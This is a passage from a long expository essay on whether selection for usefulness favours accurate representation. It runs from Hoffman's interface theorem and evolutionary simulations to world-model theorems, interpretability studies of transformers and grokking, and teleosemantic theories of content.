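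| Food | Payoff | Sweet | Sour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rich | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Fair | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Something sweet is most likely the fair food and something sour the poor one, so the Truth strategy always picks sweet and earns 65 points in 13 meals, or 5 per meal. Fitness-only picks sour, which earns 99 points in 15 meals, or 6.6 per meal, because sour things are more often the rich food.

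The theorem says that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least

$$\frac{n-3}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of percepts. "Dominates" means that Fitness-only does at least as well as Truth against either kind of opponent, and better against at least one, so that in a very large population it drives Truth to extinction. The bound is one third for four percepts, 80 percent for eleven and 98 percent for 101.

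Part of the proof is immediate, since Fitness-only chooses the territory with the highest expected payoff and no other choice can do better on average. The rest estimates how often the two strategies choose the same territory. In a 2017 preprint, Prakash and colleagues divide the $n$ ways of agreeing by the $n(n-1)/2$ ways of pairing two territories. This is odd, because pairs of different territories include no agreements. Counting all $n^2$ combinations would give a chance of agreement of $1/n$, which is even better for Fitness-only. But both counts treat the two choices as unrelated, when the strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. If each percept left little doubt about the state of the world, the strategies would nearly always agree.

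"Truth" is also a misleading name for the losing strategy. Both strategies begin with the same accurate probabilities, but Truth discards all except the highest. A doctor who treated every chest pain as indigestion, because that is the most likely cause, would be using the Truth strategy. The theorem shows only that weighing all the possibilities is better than acting on the most likely one, not that an animal is better off without accurate information.

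Prakash and colleagues could reply that they gave Fitness-only those probabilities just to make the comparison fair. They don't think perception involves inferring states of the objective world, and natural selection could build in a liking for sour things. That would work as long as the payoffs stayed the same. They say the theorem also covers changing payoffs, because Fitness-only is at least as good at every moment. But when the payoffs change, the animal has to recalculate $F(x)$, which requires knowing how likely each food is given each percept, and a built-in liking for sour things doesn't contain that information.

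### When the payoff depends on something else

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), the philosopher Manolo Martínez constructs cases in which selection for usefulness favours accurate representation. He first reproduces Hoffman's result. A sender observes a quantity between 0 and 1 and sends one of four signals, and a receiver chooses the resource with the highest-ranked signal. When the payoff peaks at a quantity of 0.5, the best code that preserves the order of the quantities yields a payoff of 0.48, while an interface code yields 0.67.

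Some of that gap comes from the receiver's rule. If the receiver could learn that a signal for medium quantities is best, the ordered code would do better. Berke and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their agents work out which colour brings the larger reward.

Martínez then makes the payoff depend on something the sender can't observe. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, dark and light trees are equally common, and the best smell is faint (about 0.2) on dark bark and strong (about 0.8) on light bark. The receiver sees the colour, so it chooses the lowest signal on dark bark and the highest on light bark. An ordered code now has a payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best interface code he tried. The ordered code does better once the peaks of the two payoff curves are more than about 0.15 apart, which is one standard deviation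 of each curve.

The sender can't signal how good a tree is, because that depends on the bark. It can only signal how strong the smell is and leave the decision to the receiver. Hoffman's favourite example, an Australian beetle, has no such second step. The males try to mate with shiny brown beer bottles, which resemble the females' wing cases. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci et al. add environmental changes to Hoffman's model and find that at least partly accurate perception then does better, a conclusion similar to Martínez's.

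### One way of seeing, many goals

Berke and colleagues start from the idea that people's goals change constantly but how things look to them mostly doesn't. A stick looks much the same whether you want to burn it or lean on it. Knowing that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long doesn't stop one from looking longer. Some psychologists think goals do alter perception, and Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on that view being wrong.

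Suppose the frog has a second goal, which is to eat the fly larvae that live in the fresher pools. When it is hungry, levels 1 to 5 are worth 20 and the others are worth nothing. The frog knows whether it wants to eat or lay eggs, but it sees the same two colours in both cases.

| Levels that share a colour | Eggs | Larvae | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4–8, and the rest | 13.9 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
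| 1–5, and 6–11 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| 6–10, and the rest | 11.7 | 13.6 | 12.7 |
| No colours (blind choice) | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |

The code tuned to eggs is almost useless for finding larvae, and dividing the pools into fresher and saltier now works better overall. The third code does slightly better still, because it gives the saltiest pools the same colour as the fresh ones. Adding a second goal therefore favours an ordered code, but not enough to make it the best.

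Berke and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale, with eleven quantities, two colours and populations of 1,000 agents. The agents started with random codes, about 99 percent of which were out of order. In each generation, every agent made 100 choices among two to eleven quantities. It always knew the current payoffs and chose the colour worth more on average. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their parent's code, but each of the code's eleven colours had a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing. Berke and colleagues left out payoffs that only rise or only fall, since those would favour ordered codes anyway. For each number of tasks, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations.

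With one task, the most common code was ordered in 8 percent of the final populations. The share rose to 12 percent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. With 2,000 tasks, 82 percent of all agents divided the quantities as evenly as possible, into groups of five and six. Another 11 percent had a code with only one quantity at the end out of place, like the frog's third code.

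The number of tasks matters less than how different they are. An animal may not need hundreds of goals for selection to favour accuracy, because many of the randomly chosen tasks were similar to each other. In another set of simulations with only two tasks, ordered codes won every time when the payoff curves overlapped by about 10 percent, and 91 percent of the time when they overlapped by half. When the curves were nearly identical, interface codes won 90 percent of the time.

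The simulations assume that similar quantities usually have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that if payoffs varied at random from one level to the next, no code would be better than any other, but they reply that an animal would then have no reason to perceive the quantity at all. That is reasonable, but it means that the tasks favour codes that preserve the order of the quantities because the payoffs are already related to that order. Prakash and colleagues allowed every possible payoff function, most of which are unrelated to the order.

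### Which distinctions are worth keeping

A mathematical account of these simulations appeared in March 2026. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, assumes a finite number of world states, each with some chance of occurring, and one code that stays the same across all tasks. In each task, an agent sees only the percept and has to estimate a number that depends on the state. For two states $w_1$ and $w_2$, he defines

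$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathrm{E}\big[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\big],$$

the average squared difference between their values over all the tasks. If two equally likely states share a percept, the best estimate is halfway between their values, and the average squared error is $\sigma^2/4$. Suppose their values differ by 10 in half of the tasks and are equal in the others. Then $\sigma^2$ is 50, and giving them the same percept costs 12.5.

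From this he proves that a code has no avoidable error if and only if it separates every pair of states for which $\sigma^2$ is above zero. Whether a pair with $\sigma^2 = 0$ shares a percept makes no difference to any task. When there are too few percepts to separate all the pairs that matter, the best code merges the states whose merging adds the least error. New tasks can add to the distinctions that matter but never remove any. Dalla Riva also shows that, under suitable assumptions about mutation, a very large population evolves towards the best code that mutation can reach.

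Hoffman's result depends on a shortage of percepts. With only one task and enough percepts, the interface and a code that separates every state both have zero error, so selection does not favour the interface.

The theorem supports accuracy only in a limited sense, because it doesn't matter which percept goes with which state. A frog that saw eleven levels of salinity as eleven different colours would have a perfect code, even if nothing about the colours suggested that level 6 lies between 5 and 7. If the frog had only two colours, order would matter, because giving neighbouring levels the same colour would do the least harm. Hoffman can therefore still say that the structure of our experience needn't resemble that of the world, but not that selection hides the differences that matter to us.

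Low error isn't a reliable sign of accuracy in this model, either. In one set of simulations with eleven states and eleven percepts, Dalla Riva compared six families of tasks. The family that distinguished the states most clearly led to populations in which about 65 percent of agents separated every state, yet these populations had the highest average error, as mutants that merged two states made large errors. In families of tasks that barely distinguished some of the states, very few agents separated every state, but their mistakes added almost nothing to the average error.

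### Agents that cope with changes

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves much less, since a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result for agents that have to cope with distribution shifts.

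The theorem assumes a world of variables linked by cause and effect, each with finitely many possible values. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The decision doesn't influence the variables that affect the payoff, so the theorem covers forecasting the weather but not playing chess. The best decision must depend on how the world works. The shifts are interventions that set a variable to a chosen value or change it by a fixed rule, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

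Under these assumptions, if an agent makes the best possible decision after every such shift, we can infer from its decisions alone how all the variables that influence the payoff, including those the agent never observes, affect one another and with what probabilities. The theorem holds for "almost all" worlds because there are finely balanced exceptions, such as worlds where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average.

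Decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose a forecaster earns one point for correctly saying whether it will rain. We tell her that, with probability $q$, somebody will make it rain, and that otherwise the weather will take its course. If the natural chance of rain is $p$, the total chance is $q + (1-q)p$, and she should predict rain when this exceeds one half. If she switches to predicting rain at $q = 0.375$, $p$ must be 0.2.

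Interventions can also reveal the direction of causes. Low barometer readings and storms go together, but a good forecaster will ignore the barometer if she knows that somebody has moved the needle by hand. If the needle caused the weather, she would still have to take the reading into account.

Real agents aren't perfect, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents with limited regret, which is how far an agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If the forecaster's regret can be as high as 0.02, she might switch at any $q$ from 0.3625 to 0.3875, and we could conclude only that $p$ is between about 0.18 and 0.22. With twice the regret, the range is about twice as wide. In the general theorem, likewise, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse,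 that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable, and with mixtures of them. The tumour classifier was tested at a second hospital on a single shift, which nobody had described to it. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. Their theorem also takes the list of variables as given. For example, whoever tells the forecaster that somebody has moved the needle has already chosen the needle as a relevant variable.

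### Agents that reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment the same and varied the goals. Here the agent's actions do change the environment, which has finitely many states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

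They prove that anyone who can see what the agent does for each goal can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of every such probability, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action leads to some state half the time and the agent is perfect at goals of 51 steps, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.10. With goals of 501 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.03. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, 501 steps are enough to keep the error to at most 0.10. The proof relies on making the agent choose between alternatives. For example, if it would rather bet on a door opening more than 30 times in 100 tries than on 30 or fewer, it is behaving as if the chance of the door opening were above about 0.3.

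The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate accurately. If $P$ is 0.01, the estimate from a perfect agent at 51 steps can be off by 0.02, which is twice the probability. A very capable agent can therefore still treat some unlikely events as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need no world model. Even if such an agent always acts perfectly, we can't infer anything definite about any of the probabilities from its actions. Like the frog with one task, it can manage with a list of what to do.

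In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require the agent to be reliable at everything, at least in a small world that it can see completely.

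Both theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or stores it in a separate part. Inspecting a network's internals provides a different kind of evidence.

### What variety can't settle

These results support the conclusion that a code selected for one fixed task can be useful while badly misdescribing the world, and that each task or shift that makes a new distinction matter removes some of those codes. Adding tasks doesn't help unless they make new distinctions matter. In the tiny tumour classifier, where heavy dye and crowded nuclei always went together, a thousand more tasks using the same slides, such as grading tumours or predicting survival, couldn't reveal which of the two the network relied on. Dalla Riva's theorem requires every state to have some chance of occurring, but slides with one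 feature and not the other had no chance of occurring without a shift.

Varied tasks also do less to favour accurate representation if an agent can use a separate code for each one. Berke and colleagues expect interface codes to survive when perception has more dimensions than there are tasks, because each dimension can specialise. The tumour classifier had 512 numbers for a single task. A network of that size could preserve every distinction it needed for a few dozen tasks without any single feature tracking a real property.

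Richens and colleagues point out that even perfect performance on every goal needn't reveal which of two simultaneous events causes the other, since both possibilities usually fit the same probabilities. Interventions can settle that question, but not questions about variables that never affect the payoff. If the difference between two states doesn't affect performance on any task under any shift, selection can't favour agents that represent it correctly.

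Van Fraassen limited his claim to observable regularities, and if payoffs depend only on observable results, no task can favour one of two theories that agree about all those results. Richens and Everitt recover hidden variables from an agent's decisions, which a realist might cite in reply. But their agent has to know when somebody has intervened on a hidden variable, so the theorem assumes that the variable exists and that someone can describe a change to it.

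## What has been found inside networks that predict well?

The theorems on world models cover agents that cope with a very wide range of goals or shifts, and most networks don't. To find out what an ordinary network has learned, researchers can train it on data from a world whose rules they know, measure how well it predicts, and check separately whether it contains anything like those rules.

### Planets without gravity

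In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that no planet moved.

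Newton explained orbits by a force between the sun and each planet, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything similar, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict this force at each point of an orbit. Someone who understood orbits through gravity should need only a few examples. They gave the network 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

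They then had the network estimate forces in a larger collection of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fit the estimates. The program produced a different formula for each of five samples of the estimates, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five left out distance. As a check, they ran the same search on the estimates of a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

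Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a formula search returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple law, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network learned no law than that it learned five.

A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so a network that has seen only paths can't work out the force. This is another reason the test might seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by revealing two of the true forces in each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal both masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance.

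The network could predict orbits without a law of gravity, as Kepler had, because each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so nothing disturbed the ellipses, and the network could minimize its loss just by continuing them correctly.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the network had trouble representing position, even before it got to gravity. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were unrelated before training. After training, the codes still reflected position only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used them to plot a circular orbit, it came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network couldn't recover distances accurately, so it couldn't find a law that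 depends on distance.

They therefore trained new networks on simulated orbits, entering the positions as ordinary numbers and adding noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions a network could use. The table shows how accurately they could calculate two kinds of quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. A score of 1 is perfect.

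| Earlier positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it. Two positions are too few for that, but they give the planet's location and velocity, which is enough for Newton's method. The networks given more positions predicted better, since fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Selection for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse, and Liu and colleagues got networks to use Newton's method only by giving them fewer positions.

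They suggest that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but this is speculation. Their evidence for the force is also weaker than 0.999 makes it look. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, is roughly

$$\frac{x_{\text{next}} - 2x_{\text{now}} + x_{\text{before}}}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

The force is approximately a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it predicts. Any network that predicts well from two positions therefore contains a close approximation of the force, whether or not it uses a law of gravity.

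A realist can still take some comfort from the Keplerian networks, because they very accurately represent the shape of an orbit, which is a real property. But van Fraassen could be equally satisfied, because the shape is also observable, whereas force is something physicists introduced to explain it.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had earlier run a similar test with taxi rides. They combined the pickup and drop-off points of real rides in Manhattan with a street map of 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

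Both networks almost always chose a street that existed. Given a new start and destination, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues could usually read the car's current intersection from the networks' internal numbers. Many researchers would have taken this as evidence of a map.

Their own test relies on the fact that a driver's options at an intersection don't depend on how she got there. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one and checking whether the network still reached the destination by real streets.

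| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wanderings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Current intersection readable | 91% | 99% |
| Same continuations from the same place | 10% | 50% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 97% |

The detours revealed a gap in the training data. A car on a shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so a network could be very bad at recovering without raising its loss. The random wanderings included cars in many unusual places, and the network trained on them handled detours far better. This result fits the theorems on world models.

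Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the second network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether a few errors could have produced this map, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The incoherent map seems to have done little practical harm, however, since the same network completed 97 percent of routes when half its turns were replaced. The test of continuations is also strict. It counts a continuation as allowed if the network gives each turn in it a probability above 1 percent, so a network can fail because of turns it would almost never choose.

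An experiment with the board game Othello, from the same work as the orbit experiment, shows more clearly what can be missing from networks that predict well. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A loss that measures only next-move prediction doesn't penalize a network for confusing two boards that allow the same next moves.

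### A network that learned to add

Networks sometimes find the general rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

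The network soon got every training pair right but almost every other pair wrong. Training continued, and after about 10,000 passes through the data the network began to get the other pairs right as well. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds.

It treats numbers as positions on a dial. On the simplest dial, each hour takes up 360/113 or about 3.19 degrees, which puts 60 at 191.2 degrees and 70 at 223.0. Together they make 414.2 degrees, a full turn plus 54.2, and that is the position of 17. The network represents these positions by their sines and cosines, so it combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

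$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B.$$

Here this gives (−0.98)(−0.73) − (−0.19)(−0.68), or about 0.59, which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees. A matching rule gives the sine.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the position of the sum. The correct answer, 17, scores 1. On this dial 18 would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers clearly, so the network uses faster dials. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely had five, on which a single hour moves the pointer 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. If all five count equally, 17 scores a total of 5 and 18 scores about −2.

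Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing contributions to the network's output. When they removed the waves at the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed everything else, it did slightly better than it had intact. The waves therefore carry information about the sum that the network uses to answer.

We can also check the network on all 12,769 pairs, whereas nobody can check a physical theory on every case.

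### Why memorizing lost

A memorized list and the trigonometric method give the same answers for the training pairs, so fitting those pairs can't favour either. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change from memorization to the trigonometric method to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Parameters then stay large only if this lowers the loss.

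Memorizing requires separate adjustments for about 3,800 training pairs, whereas the general method uses the same few waves for all of them. It can therefore give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea, describing how the two methods compete within one network. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure never showed the late improvement.

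The change was also less sudden than it looked. The trigonometric method began to form around the 1,400th pass through the data and was in place by the 9,400th, but the memorized answers still interfered with it. The network succeeded on new pairs when weight decay removed those answers.

A network can contain most of an accurate method and still fail, just as it can succeed without one. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) describes an extreme case of such failure, in networks trained to add on a 97-hour clock with 30 percent of the training answers replaced by wrong ones. The networks were right on only 0.40 percent of new pairs, which is worse than guessing, yet their weights still contained rough waves. When Swaroop rebuilt the networks with perfectly regular waves, keeping each wave's frequency and position, they were right 95.8 percent of the time. Swaroop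 also tried the procedure on random weights, to make sure that it wasn't supplying the method by itself.

There is even competition within the network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 23-hour clock, for which there are eleven possible dials. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of all eleven. They all grow during training, but one grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit, and weight decay prunes the others. This is closer to van Fraassen's picture than most of gradient descent is, because all the competitors are present at the start. But any of the eleven could be used for adding, and the one that dominates does so because the random starting values gave it a head start.

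Weight decay alone is not enough. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared different rules for calculating and applying training steps. All their networks fitted the training pairs, but under some rules they only memorized them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that a network's ability to represent sums as waves doesn't explain why training finds the waves, and looks for the explanation in the training data.

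The selectionist can explain much of this, because training favoured small parameters and answers that fitted, and neither requirement involves truth or new pairs. But small parameters go with correct answers only because addition is so regular. Swaroop too used weight decay, which keeps parameters small, but it did not prevent failure in networks that also had to fit hundreds of random mistakes. Boyce raised the same difficulty about treating simplicity as a sign of truth in science.

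### When separate networks agree

In Sager and colleagues' comparison, every training rule that led to success on new pairs of numbers produced the same trigonometric method, although it used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 hidden units under one rule and 254 under another. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found this method even in an image-generating network that receives the numbers as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different mechanisms.

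*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal that agreement like this is evidence that networks are discovering how things really are. It suggests that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and compares this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

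Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two networks by finding which items each network represents as most similar and counting how often these match. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language networks, given captions, also agreed more with vision networks given the matching pictures. But agreement between language and vision networks reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong.

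A selectionist would expect networks trained on similar data with similar objectives to arrive at similar solutions, much as eyes evolved many times. Huh and colleagues explain convergence by selective pressures. They argue that each additional task rules out some solutions, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

The repeated evolution of eyes is very good evidence that light exists, but it is no evidence about whether light consists of particles. Likewise, agreement between networks can show that there is a pattern in their data without showing what causes it. Any number of copies of the tiny tumour classifier, started at zero and trained on the same slides, would agree perfectly, including in their mistakes about over-dyed slides.

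Agreement between networks is evidence that they track a property only if they would be less likely to agree otherwise. Suppose two networks have a 90 percent chance of agreeing if both track the property, and the same chance if both rely on a quirk that their data share. Their agreement is then not evidence for either explanation. If their data came from sources with no quirks in common, the chance of agreeing without tracking the property might fall to 10 percent, and agreement would favour tracking by nine to one. Pictures and captions are better sources for this comparison than two batches of pictures, but they may still share quirks because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about it.

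The mathematical part of Huh and colleagues' argument is also more modest than its name suggests. They show that, under certain assumptions, some training methods lead to networks in which the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If red and orange each appear in 10 percent of scenes, chance would put them together in 1 percent. If they actually appear together in 4 percent, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. Networks trained on pictures and on text reach the same values if each kind of data captures events completely, which real captions never do. Even then, they have converged on facts about which observations go together, and van Fraassen never denied that there are such facts.

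Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement can't establish what a network represents. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal feature that responds to dogs, and also to horses in bad light, might represent dogs and misrepresent the horses, or it might correctly represent a broader category that includes both. Two networks with this feature would agree completely in either case.

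Some of the measured agreement between networks may be spurious. Landau and Keren report a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, which can make them look more alike. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, and a more modest, local kind of agreement remained.

Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a feature. The research on clock arithmetic did this, so the agreement it found between networks is more informative than a similarity score. We know which calculation the networks share, and that removing it from Nanda and colleagues' network ruins the answers. Nobody has yet analyzed a large vision or language network so completely.

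## What is a learned concept selected for, and what follows for moral concepts?

When a frog sees a fly, a state of its brain responds to something that is at once a fly, a meal and a small dark speck. Many philosophers of mind think the state's history of selection determines which of these it represents. If they are right, a concept can be a product of selection and still be about something real, because selection determines what the concept is about.

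This idea runs into difficulty when two properties usually occur together, such as being true and being believed by people, in the case of networks that learn from people's writing or ratings.

### Small balls and green balls

Elliott Sober took an example from his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes. The holes get smaller from top to bottom, so shaking the toy sends only the smallest balls to the bottom. In the version described in Luque's *From Toys to Games* (2016), the smallest balls happen to be green. So only green balls reach the bottom, although colour plays no part in how the toy sorts them.

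In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection *of* a trait if individuals with it do better on average than individuals without it, and selection *for* a trait if having it causes them to do better. By these definitions, the toy involves selection of green balls and of small balls, but selection only for smallness. Adding a small red ball and a large green one would test this, since only the red one would reach the bottom.

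Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in 2010 that natural selection cannot select for one trait rather than another if the two always occur together, as the heart's pumping and thumping do. They accepted that science can separate causes from correlations elsewhere. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can try each separately. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that biologists do the same when they disable one of two genes that always occur together and see how the animals fare. Selection has no mind, but it can still favor hearts for pumping rather than thumping because only pumping helps keep animals alive.

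The distinction applies even without a filter, which matters because gradient descent discards no networks. Luque imagines blue balls that make two copies of themselves in each round and red balls that make one. Starting from one of each, there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones after five rounds. Nothing removed any red balls, but there was still selection for being blue.

Suppose the tiny tumour classifier had relied entirely on dye, in a hospital where heavy dye, crowded nuclei and metastasis always went together. Its dye feature was active on every slide with crowded nuclei, but the nuclei had no effect on it, so there was no selection for responding to them. The feature responded to dye, and this lowered the loss because the heavily dyed slides were labelled metastatic. Sober's distinction doesn't settle whether the feature is about dye or metastasis.

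### What the frog's eye is for

Teleosemantics is the view that what a state represents depends on the biological function of the system that produces or uses it. On the usual account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why selection kept things of that kind. The heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that can't pump still has that function. Teleosemanticists use this idea to explain how a thought can be mistaken. Mistakes are hard to explain if a state represents whatever causes it, because if a windblown piece of paper made you think "cat", your concept of a cat would cover paper too.

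Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, states a general version of the view. A state represents a situation if selection favoured the mechanism that produces the state because it did so in that situation. The situation must therefore have been more likely when the state occurred, and it must have mattered to the animal. The state need not have been a reliable sign of the situation. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. Even if most slaps were false alarms, the signal could still mean danger, provided that it saved enough beavers.

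This changes how Augustine's explanation of the mouse relates to the Darwinist's. If mice have a certain brain state because it made their ancestors run when cats were near, then teleosemantics implies that the state represents cats, or perhaps danger. Van Fraassen used this history to avoid talking about the mouse's thoughts, but on this view it would be the reason the mouse has a thought about cats. The history would also show that the state occurred near cats often enough in the past to be useful, but not whether it will do so in the future.

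Philosophers disagree about whether training is the right kind of history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats it as artificial selection and says the function of a network's weights depends on their role in lowering the loss. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are less sure that training is selection, but point out that learning may be enough on Nicholas Shea's theory.

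The traditional view implies that if an AlphaFold 2 came into existence fully formed, its internal tables would represent nothing because they had no history, even though it would predict protein structures just as well. Philosophers discuss the same problem using "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by accident. Landau and Keren think Shea's theory offers a useful response because it depends less on evolutionary history.

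### Flies and pellets

Frogs can't distinguish flies from other small dark things that move at the right speed, so they also snap at pellets. If most such things in the frog's ancestral environment were flies, detecting flies and detecting small dark moving things would have been equally useful, and the same mechanism would have done both.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander resolve this differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so for her the state represents food. Neander looks at what the visual system could respond to. It wasn't sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that, and for Neander the state represents something small, dark and moving.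 The table applies their theories to the dye feature as well.

| | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|
| The frog's state represents | food | something small, dark and moving |
| Snapping at a pellet is | a mistake | correct seeing, but a bad meal |
| The dye feature represents | metastasis | heavy dye |
| Responding to an over-dyed healthy slide is | a mistake | correct detection of dye |

Some philosophers have tried to settle the question by imagining a different past. If specks had usually been pellets, frogs would not have evolved to snap at them, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at those. The mechanism therefore seems to be for catching flies.

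Goode and Griffiths objected in 1995 that this argument proves too much. If flies had not been good for frogs, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was good for them. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents "something that increases fitness", and so does every other evolved state. In trained networks, every feature would represent "something that lowers the loss", so the theory would be useless for telling features apart.

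Artiga agrees with Goode and Griffiths that the argument misuses Sober's distinction but rejects their diagnosis of the mistake. One difference is that we test Sober's toy by changing the balls and keeping the toy the same, whereas the argument about red triangles requires a frog with a different visual system. Goode and Griffiths think the ambiguity is harmless, since a neuroscientist can talk about specks and an ecologist about flies. Artiga replies that what the frog represents would then depend on the interests of whoever is studying it.

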